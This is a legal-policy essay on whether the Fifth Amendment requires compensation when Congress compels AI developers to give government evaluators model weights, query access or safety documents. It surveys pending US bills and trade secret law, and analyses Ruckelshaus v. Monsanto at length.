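# Constitutional limits on compelling AI developers to hand models to government evaluators

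## What would AI developers have to hand over, and to whom?

The US federal government tests some of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models before the public can use them, with the consent of the companies that build them. Several bills in Congress would instead require developers to let evaluators question a model, read its documentation or, under some of the bills, hold a copy of the model itself. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, so the government may have to pay developers for what it receives. Constitutional rules on speech and searches are also relevant to whether Congress can impose such a duty. No court has yet ruled on compelled access to a model's inner workings.

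A finished AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting text, images or other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without the developer's help. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Some other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a duty to give the government a copy would be little burden once the model is released. The dispute is mostly about closed models, especially the most capable ones, called frontier models.

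### Four kinds of access

The least intrusive demand is for documents and evaluation results: the developer's safety plans, test reports, incident records, and sometimes an account of how it trained the model. Evaluators learn from these what the developer looked for, found and decided to do, but they have to take the results on trust. If a developer never tested whether its model could help someone break into a power grid, it has no document on that question, and a regulator who sees only documents may not notice the gap. State transparency laws already require some of these documents and let companies redact their secrets.

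With query access, evaluators send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while the weights stay with the developer. They can ask questions the developer did not ask, repeat a test to check a reported result, and set every company's model the same tasks. A commercial model usually refuses dangerous requests, so testing it measures how well the refusals work rather than what the model could do without them. To measure the underlying ability, evaluators need a version with the safeguards switched off. Even with that version, they cannot look at the computation behind an answer or easily confirm that the model they tested is the one the company later sells. The developer can usually read their questions too, which is a problem when the questions draw on classified intelligence about weapons.

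With on-site access, evaluators examine or run the model, including its weights, on systems the developer controls. They can record the model's internal activity while it works on a task, which sometimes reveals information that its answers don't. They can also train it a little more to see whether a suppressed ability comes back, and compare the weights they tested with those in the released product. The developer still sets the conditions of access, and can watch the work, forbid copying and require the evaluators to leave at the end of the day.

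Weight transfer removes those conditions. The developer delivers a copy of the weights to systems that the government or its contractor controls. Evaluators can then do anything they could do on-site, for as long as they like and without the developer watching. They can use a classified network to test how the model handles secret material that they could hardly bring to a company's offices. They can also retest the same copy a year later with a better method. This is by far the heaviest demand on the developer. A second copy gives thieves another target, and no technical barrier stops an agency that holds the weights from using the model for its own work instead of buying access.

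This ranking is only a rough guide to commercial harm. Source code, training data and a full description of a model's design all count as documents, yet a competitor might learn more from them than from months of queries. The harm therefore depends largely on who receives the material. Under confidential access, evaluators see the secret and must keep it from the public and from competitors. Under public disclosure, the developer or the agency publishes the secret or gives it to anyone who asks.

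### Testing by agreement

At present, the federal government mostly relies on AI developers to grant access voluntarily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models under agreements with at least five companies. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026.

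NIST said in that day's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from across the government may take part. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This suggests that some models may run on machines outside the developer's control, which would mean the developer had agreed to transfer the weights, but NIST did not give details. In exchange, the companies get findings they can use to improve their products and a main government contact for testing.

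Consent matters legally because a company that hands something over by agreement will struggle to claim that the government took it. But during 2026 it became harder to judge how freely companies consent. In early June President Trump signed an executive order to set up voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On August 4 the White House met the leading AI companies to settle how the reviews would work. The result was a voluntary framework that the government has kept private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for binding federal rules.

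ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from August 2026, makes a much stronger claim. It alleges that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." If this is right, some developers may be cooperating because they fear a delay, and the arrangement is voluntary more in form than in practice. But ARI has an interest in promoting legislation, and the allegation is hard to check because the framework is secret.

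On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), so it deals with how companies supervise themselves. An executive order that day made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

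### The bills that would compel access

The broadest demand is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a level that only the largest training runs reach. The Department of Energy would run an evaluation program, and every covered developer would have to take part and give the Secretary of Energy, on request, the materials the program needs. These may include the system's code, its training data, its weights, the software that implements it, and detailed information about its training and design.

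The bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered system without complying. Deployment includes releasing the system, selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. A developer that takes part and hands over what the Secretary requests could deploy its model whatever the tests show, so the bill would not require the "pre-market approvals" mentioned in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

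In return, the developer gets permission to deploy and a formal report on the risks that the testers identified. But the duty to take part begins before deployment, when a company takes steps to start a training run for a system meant for commercial use, and the daily fine applies even if the company never releases the system. Without a release, the permission is worth nothing, and the demand comes close to a bare mandate, meaning a duty to hand something over that is enforced only by penalties, with nothing given in return.

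The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no confidentiality clause. It provides for classified testing, which restricts who may see the government's work, but it has no rule on what the department may do with a developer's secrets or when it must delete a copy of the weights. It also calls for independent third-party assessments where feasible, without setting terms for what the third parties may see or keep. General federal law on trade secrets in government files would have to govern these matters. The program must also develop oversight options that include "potential nationalization." A developer's lawyers would surely quote that phrase if they wanted to argue that the government planned more than testing. Senator Marsha Blackburn has included a title with closely matching section headings in a broader Senate draft.

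U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* in July 2026. It would require providers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights and the files and software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The bill defines a frontier model by its performance, or potential performance, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, not by a computing threshold. Providers would also attest on a public registry that they had submitted the model to an NSA test-bed, so a copy would very probably leave the developer's servers, although "access" alone could mean a visit to those servers. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) also summarizes the duty as one to provide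 the weights.

The bill requires a provider to give the NSA access to its model, though Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described the bill as mandatory government testing. The NSA gives the provider security guidance, which the provider may follow or ignore, and has no power under the bill to stop a release. A provider that does not give access faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that its model is available without this guidance. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access to it.

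The bill's confidentiality terms give developers little protection from competitors. The NSA would open the test-bed to other federal agencies, to operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, and to private firms that build or maintain those operators' information systems. Microsoft and Google both do this kind of work and develop frontier models, so a competitor's engineers could gain access to a developer's unreleased model. The bill requires a secure environment, and the NSA must limit what researchers publish as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. But the publication limit does not bar a competitor from privately using what it learns, and the access provision sets no date for deleting the weights.

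Warner has a second AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. On September 29, 2026, the day of the White House accord, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

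The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, relies instead on private examiners. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would have access to all the materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer could forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also retain a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. This organization would judge whether the safety measures are adequate and report to the department at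 least every six months.

Under the audit and verification provisions of the FRONTIER Act, private examiners get something like on-site access and reports go to the government, but the weights stay where they are. The provisions also protect trade secrets much more carefully than the two Senate bills do. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the redaction and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. The department must write rules for protecting trade secrets in the reports it receives. A breach of the transparency and audit rules costs up to $1 million a day. A large developer would also need a current disclosure statement on file before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but the statement covers little beyond ownership and contact details. The sponsors' discussion draft of June 2026 would have benefited developers by overriding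 state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported.

Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would go further by letting the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. A developer could then hand over everything and still be barred from releasing its model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, says developers would owe a duty of care that required them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Klobuchar has insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, but who would run the tests was still in dispute. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the terms on secrecy were unknown, and the talks had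 stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

ARI's blueprint combines several of these ideas and is more explicit about the safeguards. Federal examiners would test models and continuously supervise the largest developers, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Developers would file confidential quarterly disclosures on how far they have automated their own research. The government could halt a dangerous model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. In return, developers that comply with the federal rules would satisfy any equivalent or less demanding state requirements.

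Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Any bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and the details may well change.

### What counts as a taking

Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the access provision of Warner's July bill offers developers any money for what they hand over. That makes the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment relevant, since it lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. The government may take a field to build a road, for example, if it pays the owner a fair price.

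Courts recognize two main kinds of taking. A per se taking counts as a taking whatever the government's purpose. The chief example is the physical appropriation of property, as when officials carry off a farmer's grain and owe the farmer its value. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but a rule restricts it so severely that the law treats the rule as a taking. To establish a regulatory taking, the owner usually has to win under the Penn Central test, named after a 1978 Supreme Court case. A court weighs the rule's economic impact, its interference with the owner's investment-backed expectations (what the owner could reasonably count on from the law when investing) and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win under this test, so a developer would much prefer to call weight transfer a physical appropriation rather than regulation, and the government would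 prefer the reverse.

Most of the bills make access to a model a condition of permission to release it. The government can then argue that it is requesting access in exchange for a benefit. This defense has limits, because a demand that someone give up a constitutional right in return for a permit is an unconstitutional condition if it is not properly related to the benefit.

The property at stake would usually be a trade secret. This is information, such as a soft drink recipe, that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. After someone else copies a trade secret, the owner still has the information but may lose the secrecy that made it valuable. A developer that wants compensation must therefore first show that its weights, test results or safety documents are property that the Fifth Amendment protects.

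## Are weights, evaluation results and safety documents constitutional property?

The Constitution does not define property, so courts look for a property right in another body of law, usually state law, and then decide whether the Fifth Amendment protects it. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects information that is a trade secret under state law. A developer therefore has to show that each thing the government demands qualifies as a trade secret.

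Nearly every state has adopted a version of the same model trade secret statute, whose wording is close to the federal definition that Villasenor (2025) set out for a House subcommittee in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*. That definition covers business, scientific and technical information of every kind, however the owner stores it. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, the information must have economic value, and people who could profit from it must not be able to readily discover it by proper means. Economic value is the hardest requirement to prove for some of the material that evaluators want, because a company can keep information secret for reasons unrelated to competitors.

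### Weights and training methods

Closed weights fit the definition of a trade secret well, since developers guard them and a copy would spare a competitor the cost of training. The main puzzle is that trade secret law grew up around secrets that their owners knew, and nobody at the company understands what most of the numbers do. Villasenor argues that this makes no difference, because the definition concerns what outsiders don't know. He imagines an employee who has an AI system print a description of an algorithm the system developed on its own. The employee quits before reading the description, then studies it and builds a rival product. Villasenor thinks it would make no sense to deny the company a claim just because its staff had never understood the algorithm.

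He adds that an owner who sues must still describe the secret in some detail. That should be easy for weights, because the developer can point to a particular file. A developer would have a harder time suing over what evaluators with on-site access had learned about the model's inner workings if it couldn't say what that was.

Openly released weights are not trade secrets, because publication ended their secrecy. But companies that call their models open usually withhold something, such as the training data, source code or methods. A developer could therefore have a strong claim over its training data even if it has none over its weights. Weights that a developer plans to publish next month are still secret today, but that secrecy gives it only a month's lead.

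Training recipes are the most conventional secrets on the list. They include how the developer selects and filters data, divides it between stages of training, and chooses the settings that work best. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that precise methods like these are easier to protect than general summaries because a rival can follow precise instructions and get the same result. For example, a developer that has found an unusually efficient rule for filtering data can tell the public that it filters its data without revealing the rule. That general statement is worth little to a competitor, so it is probably not a trade secret.

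Hattingh was writing about AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. The AI company xAI sued to block it, but a federal court refused to do so in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any actual secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which makes it harder to argue that such summaries reveal anything valuable.

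A developer also can't claim all of its staff's know-how as property. Villasenor notes that engineers who change jobs may take the general skill and experience they gained, but not their old employer's algorithms.

### Test results, test sets and safety documents

Whether internal evaluation results count as property depends largely on why the developer wants to keep them secret. Villasenor writes that trade secret law can protect what a company learns from testing about how to improve its system. A table showing which changes to training made a model better at writing software would very probably qualify, since it could save a rival months of work.

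A result showing that the model gives useful help with a cyberattack is less clearly a trade secret. The developer may want to hide it because it would alarm customers or regulators, and that damage does not depend on a competitor using the information. The developer could respond that the federal definition covers information if someone else could profit from its "disclosure or use", and that a rival could profit by advertising the flaw. But that reading would make almost any embarrassing fact about a product a trade secret, so there is good reason to expect judges to resist it.

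*The Public History of Trade Secrets* (Kapczynski, 2022) describes a similar argument by airbag manufacturers, who told a federal appeals court that the performance characteristics of their airbags were trade secrets, and lost. The case is only a rough guide, because influential courts use a narrower definition of a trade secret in Freedom of Information Act cases. Still, the distinction between how a product performs and how a company makes it applies easily to AI.

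Private test sets are unpublished collections of questions and answers that a developer uses to measure its models. They should qualify, since the definition expressly includes compilations. A competitor that obtained a test set could train its own model on the answers and report a score that overstated the model's ability. The owner would also lose a measuring tool it had paid to build. Some test sets, such as those on biological weapons, are secret mainly because they are dangerous. Danger alone does not satisfy the definition, so the owner would still have to show commercial value. If an outside organisation wrote the test, any claim probably belongs to it rather than the developer.

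Safety documents mix general policy with technical detail. A company's promise to test for certain dangers before release is a general statement of policy, and many developers publish such promises anyway. The same document may explain how a filter detects dangerous requests, or how the company protects its weights from theft. An executive order of October 2023, since revoked, would have required companies to report the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the weights of certain large models. Villasenor warned that hackers working for foreign states would immediately target the resulting database. A court would probably have to review a safety document passage by passage and protect only the technical details.

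### What the government's own evaluators find

Suppose CAISI's staff test an unreleased model and discover a weakness that the developer had missed. The simplest view is that the finding belongs to the government, because government employees made it through their own questions and work. The developer neither produced the information nor kept it secret.

A developer could use Villasenor's reasoning to challenge that view. If a company can own a secret it does not understand, perhaps it already owned the fact about its model that the evaluators uncovered. This seems to take the reasoning too far, because owning a product doesn't ordinarily mean owning every fact that a tester can establish about it, and federal trade secret law treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn how something works. Once the model is on sale, a customer could run the same test.

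The developer has a stronger case before release, when evaluators can find things only because the developer gave them access. Its case is stronger still if the evaluators' report reproduces part of a secret, such as a description of the model's design or instructions for disabling a safeguard, because the report then contains the developer's information as well as the government's. Developers and agencies can settle much of this in advance by agreeing who may use the findings and who may publish them.

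### Why developers rely on secrecy

AI companies depend on trade secrecy partly because copyright and patents suit them badly, as *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains. Copyright protects works with a human author. People write source code, but a mathematical process produces the weights, so weights may have no author in the legal sense. Patents are available for some AI inventions, but only if the applicant can define the invention specifically and it is more than an abstract idea. A description of a new algorithm or model design may be too abstract. According to Musser, most progress comes from better data, more computing power, good management and accumulated know-how, and little of that would fit in a patent application.

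This makes developers unusually vulnerable to disclosure rules. Unlike a patent or copyright, a trade secret ends once the information becomes public, and the developer may have no other right to rely on.

Secrets can also leak through ordinary use of the model. In distillation, someone sends a model a large number of inputs, collects the outputs and trains a second, usually smaller model to imitate them. The copy can reproduce much of the original's behavior for far less money. In a membership inference attack, an outsider uses carefully chosen inputs to help work out whether a particular text was in the training data.

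A government lawyer might therefore argue that a model on public sale holds no secret, because competitors can readily discover what it does. But distillation produces a second model with different weights that only approximates the first one's behavior, so the original weights stay secret even if their commercial value falls. The developer can also point to the word "readily", since a good imitation can take a great many queries. A developer that limits suspicious accounts and forbids copying in its terms of use can say it has taken reasonable measures.

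Letting evaluators query the model should not destroy the secret either, as long as they keep the outputs confidential and use them only for testing. The risk would be greater if they shared a large collection of outputs from an unreleased model with outside researchers, because a competitor could train on it. After release, the developer would struggle to claim that the outputs themselves are secret, because it sells the same answers to customers.

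### Why patents get weaker treatment

A trade secret could have more constitutional protection than a patent, even though it has no registration or expiry date and no government official examines it. Much of the case law comes from a dispute over Zoltek's patent on a method of making carbon-fiber sheets. Zoltek alleged that suppliers to Lockheed Martin had used the method for the F-22 fighter jet. A federal statute, Section 1498, lets patent owners sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation," but not over claims that arise abroad. Because part of the work had taken place in Japan, the trial court let Zoltek claim a taking instead.

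In *Zoltek Corporation v. United States* (2006), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles patent cases, rejected a patent owner's takings claim against the government. The panel considered itself bound by an 1894 Supreme Court decision that barred such claims for patent infringement. The judges added that patent rights are "a creature of federal law," for which Congress had provided its own remedy. They acknowledged that the 1894 decision might be inconsistent with *Monsanto*, but said that only the Supreme Court could overrule it.

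The Federal Circuit vacated the 2006 opinion in *Zoltek Corporation v. United States* (2012). It held that Section 1498 covered Zoltek's claim and said it therefore did not need to decide whether there had been a taking. But the rule has survived. In *Golden v. United States* (2026), a ruling that does not bind later panels, the court applied a 2020 precedent under which patent owners who allege government infringement can sue only under Section 1498.

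These cases determine which lawsuit a patent owner may bring, but not whether a patent is private property. *The Public Franchise Tradition as a Limit on Patent Takings* (Dolbow, 2025) explains that the Supreme Court has sent mixed signals on that question. In *Oil States* (2018), the Court called a patent a "public franchise," meaning a privilege that the government grants on its own terms, and let the Patent Office cancel patents without a court trial. It also warned against reading the decision to mean that patents are not property under the Takings Clause. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court had repeated a nineteenth-century remark that the government cannot use a patented invention without just compensation.

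These cases would do little to help the government argue that weights are not property. Congress creates patents and can limit them, but trade secrets have a separate basis in state law, on which *Monsanto* relies. Patent owners do have one practical advantage, because Congress has already agreed to pay them under Section 1498. That section also covers copyrights but not trade secrets, so a developer may have to rely on the Constitution itself for compensation.

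### The dispute over information as property

Scholars disagree about whether *Monsanto* was right to treat information this way. Epstein (2004), in *The Constitutional Protection of Trade Secrets Under the Takings Clause*, defends strong protection. He regards intellectual property as continuous with tangible property and warns against exaggerating their differences. He also calls the line that courts draw between physical and regulatory takings "intellectually indefensible." If he is right, a developer should get no less protection when the government copies a file than when it seizes a machine. His best argument is that secrets are fragile, because a single gap in the legal system can end their protection everywhere. A right that courts enforce against competitors is therefore worth little if a regulator can publish the secret without compensating its owner.

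Kapczynski, a Yale law professor, thinks this view has the history backwards. Trade secret law began as rules about fair competition and commercial morality, she argues, and only later did lawyers and economists recast it as a kind of intellectual property. She points to largely forgotten cases from the laissez-faire era, when judges were striking down many economic regulations but the Supreme Court still rejected trade secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know what it was buying. She concludes from these cases that legislatures may make disclosure a condition of entering a market whenever the information "helps illuminate the nature of a product or service."

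She also gives a practical reason for a weaker right: usually only the company has the facts needed to refute its claim of secrecy. Companies have made such claims about the number of workers at a planned data center, the chemicals that gas drillers pump underground and the prices of medicines. A company can also enlarge its claimed property by keeping more information secret, whereas landowners do not decide where their land ends.

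In an article excerpted by The Living Library, the law professor Christopher Morten argues that federal agencies have long had statutory and constitutional authority to obtain private secrets and publish them in the public interest. He says that many regulators' authority extends even to genuine trade secrets. If he is right, companies in regulated industries have always held their secrets subject to the government's power to reveal some of them.

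A defender of Epstein's position can reply that the long history of compulsory disclosure shows that governments may demand information, but doesn't settle whether they must pay for it. Governments have always been able to take land for roads, yet they still owe the owner its value. Kapczynski's rule also has no obvious limit, since nearly everything about a product reveals something about its nature. Her side can answer that food and drug labels reveal facts that manufacturers would sometimes prefer to hide. Many such ordinary disclosure laws could hardly have existed if the government had had to compensate every company for its lost secrecy.

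Lower courts have to follow *Monsanto* whatever they think of the history, and Musser notes that the Supreme Court still cites the case favorably. Kapczynski and Morten are therefore more likely to influence what counts as a trade secret, and what a company could reasonably expect, than to persuade a court that secrets are not property. Their arguments are also much stronger for test results, which show buyers what a model can do and how it might fail, than for weights. Publishing the weights would give away the product, which goes well beyond the labeling and safety rules that Kapczynski wants to protect.

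### Documents that a statute orders into existence

Several bills before Congress would require developers to write documents they might not otherwise write, such as risk assessments and incident reports. If the same law also provided for a document's publication, a developer could hardly claim that it had invested in the document expecting it to stay secret.

Hattingh makes a similar point about AB 2013. He argues that high-level summaries of AI training data are too new to have a long tradition of protection from regulation, despite xAI's appeal to the long American tradition of protecting trade secrets. He adds that AI regulation was just beginning when xAI developed its methods, so the company could not reasonably assume that no disclosure rules would follow.

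The argument is strongest when the information did not exist before the document. If Congress orders a test that a developer would never have run and provides from the start that the result will be public, the developer has little basis for expecting secrecy, though it could rely on a promise of confidentiality if Congress made one. The argument is weaker when the document repeats an existing secret. A training recipe remains a trade secret even if a statute requires the developer to copy it into a report. Otherwise, the government could escape the Takings Clause by asking for everything in writing. The argument is also weaker when a law covers models released before it was passed. AB 2013 reaches back to models released since January 2022, and developers of the earlier ones could not have considered the rule when deciding whether to release them.

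## What did the Supreme Court decide about compelled pesticide data?

Lawyers for both a developer and the government would start with *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). The Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property and decided when a regulator that already holds a company's secrets must pay for using or publishing them. This depended mainly on what protection the law provided when the company submitted them. Monsanto had submitted data under three successive sets of rules. It lost under two of them but had a possible claim for payment under the other.

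### What Monsanto had to hand over

A pesticide registration is a federal license to sell a pesticide. Companies have needed one since 1947, when Congress passed the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, or FIFRA. At first the act dealt mostly with labels, and the Department of Agriculture could ask for tests that supported a label's claims. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over in 1970. Two years later Congress required that a pesticide not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" to be registered. Applicants therefore have to submit studies of how the chemical affects people, wildlife and plants, and how long it persists after use.

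Monsanto was one of a fairly small group of companies that invented new active ingredients, the chemicals in pesticides that kill pests. The trial judge found that developing a possible product typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and that the whole process could take 14 to 22 years. The average company tested 20,000 other chemicals for each one that reached the market. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave the government. It kept those studies under tight security because they helped it develop other products and would have helped its competitors too.

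Monsanto objected to two powers EPA had under amendments Congress passed in 1978. One was reuse, in which EPA relies on one company's studies to decide a competitor's application. The competitor only has to cite the studies, which it may never see, and avoids the cost of repeating them. Because its product usually contains the same active ingredient, the industry calls the result a "me-too" registration.

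EPA's other power was to disclose health, safety and environmental data to qualified members of the public who asked, even if the data were trade secrets. It could release manufacturing processes and some details about inert ingredients, the substances that companies mix with the active ingredient, only if it found that doing so was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk.

The trial judge ruled for Monsanto on both points. He found that reuse gave its competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense." He also found that disclosure destroyed valuable property and did little for the public, since buyers could already rely on the label and EPA's approval of the product. He permanently barred EPA from applying the provisions. Other federal courts had rejected similar challenges. EPA appealed.

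### Why the date of submission mattered

EPA agreed before trial that much of the data contained or related to trade secrets, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide which studies qualified under Missouri law. EPA argued that FIFRA, a federal law, had displaced Monsanto's property rights under state law. The Court answered that if Congress could do this, the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality." By analogy, Congress could not avoid paying AI developers simply by declaring that they have no property in their weights.

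The Court then asked whether reuse or disclosure took that property. It listed the three Penn Central factors but decided the case on one, Monsanto's reasonable investment-backed expectations. Congress had changed the rules in 1972 and 1978, so what Monsanto could reasonably expect changed over time.

Before October 22, 1972, FIFRA barred officials from revealing formulas but had no rule about health and safety data. The main protection was the Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal law that punishes federal employees who reveal business secrets without legal authority. The Court held that this did not guarantee secrecy, because Congress could always authorize disclosure later, and companies should have anticipated that given the public's long-standing concern about pesticides. Monsanto's case against reuse was weaker still, since the Trade Secrets Act does not cover what an agency does with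 data internally. A trade association had also told senators in 1972 that officials already reused data. EPA could therefore reuse or publish all data submitted in this period without paying.

The rules in force from October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978, were much better for Monsanto because a company could mark its trade secrets when it submitted them, and EPA then needed consent to publish them or use them for another company's application. The Court called this an "explicit governmental guarantee" and held that breaking it would defeat a reasonable expectation. Monsanto could still use the studies itself, but that did not matter, because a trade secret is valuable only while its owner can exclude others.

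Even for this period, the Court found only a possible taking. Monsanto would have to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, that it had marked them as such at the time, and that EPA's action broke the guarantee. It would also have to show that the compensation FIFRA required from competitors did not cover its loss. No arbitrator had yet set that compensation, so nobody could say whether it would fall short.

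From October 1, 1978, the amended act gave companies notice of how EPA could use and publish their data. The Court held that if a company knows these conditions and chooses to submit its data so that it can sell a pesticide, the submission "can hardly be called a taking," provided the conditions are "rationally related to a legitimate Government interest." This test is easy to satisfy, because a court does not ask whether the condition is wise or whether a milder one would have worked.

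Monsanto argued that requiring it to give up its property to get a permit was an unconstitutional condition. The Court replied that the government could restrict pesticide sales, which Monsanto had not disputed. It also noted that Monsanto kept expanding its research and submitting data after 1978, which suggested that the company thought the bargain worthwhile. If Monsanto cared more about keeping a pesticide's data secret than about selling the pesticide in the United States, the Court said, it could sell it only abroad. Later decisions have narrowed this idea of a voluntary exchange.

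If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, Congress could specify exactly what an agency may do with a model, which would leave developers little room to claim that they had expected something else. If Congress promised confidentiality, the government might have to pay for breaking that promise, even if a later Congress changed the law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains no such promise, so a developer would have to rely on general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act, which did not help Monsanto.

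The Court also assessed a company's expectations as of the date it submitted its data, which could be years after it had paid for the research. The government could use this point against a developer that trained its model before Congress passed an access law. But the analogy is imperfect. Congress had regulated insecticides since 1910, and the Court relied on that kind of history when it held that Monsanto should have anticipated disclosure. A developer could respond that nobody training a model a few years ago had comparable warning.

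### Justice O'Connor's objection

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing only for herself in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company* (1984), agreed with most of the decision but not with its treatment of data from before 1972. She thought that publishing those data would be a taking, because the law had forbidden officials to publish them, officials had not published them in practice, and applicants had not expected them to.

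Justice O'Connor was "frankly puzzled" by the majority's reliance on the history of regulation. The government regulated pesticides at least as heavily after 1972 as before, so if regulation defeated an expectation of secrecy before 1972, it should have defeated one afterward too. She also could not see why the 1972 guarantee was a better basis for expecting secrecy than the Trade Secrets Act. The act threatened officials with criminal punishment, whereas the 1972 provision had no penalty unless the official meant to defraud someone. The majority seemed to assume that companies could rely on a promise of secrecy only if Congress had put it in the pesticide statute itself, which O'Connor found strange because companies like Monsanto have lawyers who read other federal statutes too.

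She was more cautious about reuse inside EPA. Such reuse might hurt Monsanto in the United States but would not affect its position in foreign markets, so a company might accept it without accepting public disclosure. She would have sent that question back to the trial judge for more evidence of what Monsanto had expected.

O'Connor seems to have the better argument about publication, since it is odd to say that a criminal ban on disclosure gives companies no reason to expect secrecy. But the majority's view is the law, and it bears directly on AI bills that rely on general statutes to protect confidentiality.

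### What counts as a loss, and as a public use

In a footnote, the Supreme Court limited which harms can count as a taking. There may be a taking if EPA's action helps a competitor register a product more easily or improve its technology. But if disclosure reveals that a pesticide has harmful side effects, and the company loses sales because customers value the product less, that loss "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret."

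The footnote would greatly help the government in a dispute over AI test results. Suppose an agency publishes a report finding that a model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks, and several large customers cancel their contracts. Under the Court's reasoning, the developer could not recover those lost sales as a taking of its trade secrets. It would have a better claim if the report also showed competitors how to reproduce a valuable training method.

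Monsanto also argued that EPA, by reusing its data, was taking it for the private benefit of competitors and not for public use. The Court accepted that competitors benefited most directly, but it found a sufficient public purpose in Congress's aims of avoiding wasteful duplication of research and bringing new products to market sooner. It told Monsanto to take its dispute over the economics to Congress.

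The Court was equally deferential about publication, reasoning that Congress should decide how much the public should know. It added that publication lets outsiders check EPA's decisions and helps people judge the risks of the products they use. Under this ruling, an AI developer would have little chance of showing that government safety testing lacks a public purpose.

The Court also lifted the trial judge's ban on enforcing the provisions, because an owner who can sue the government for payment generally cannot stop the taking.

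### The bargain in the pesticide statute

Congress adopted the 1978 rules after its first attempt failed. The 1972 amendments let EPA reuse data that were not trade secrets if the later applicant paid, and EPA had to settle disputes over the price. Companies said that nearly all their safety data were trade secrets, EPA said that few were, and the two sides went to court. New registrations "ground to a virtual halt," as a Senate report put it. Representatives of the large manufacturers then worked out a compromise with the companies that wanted to rely on their data, under which later applicants would still pay but private arbitrators would set the amount.

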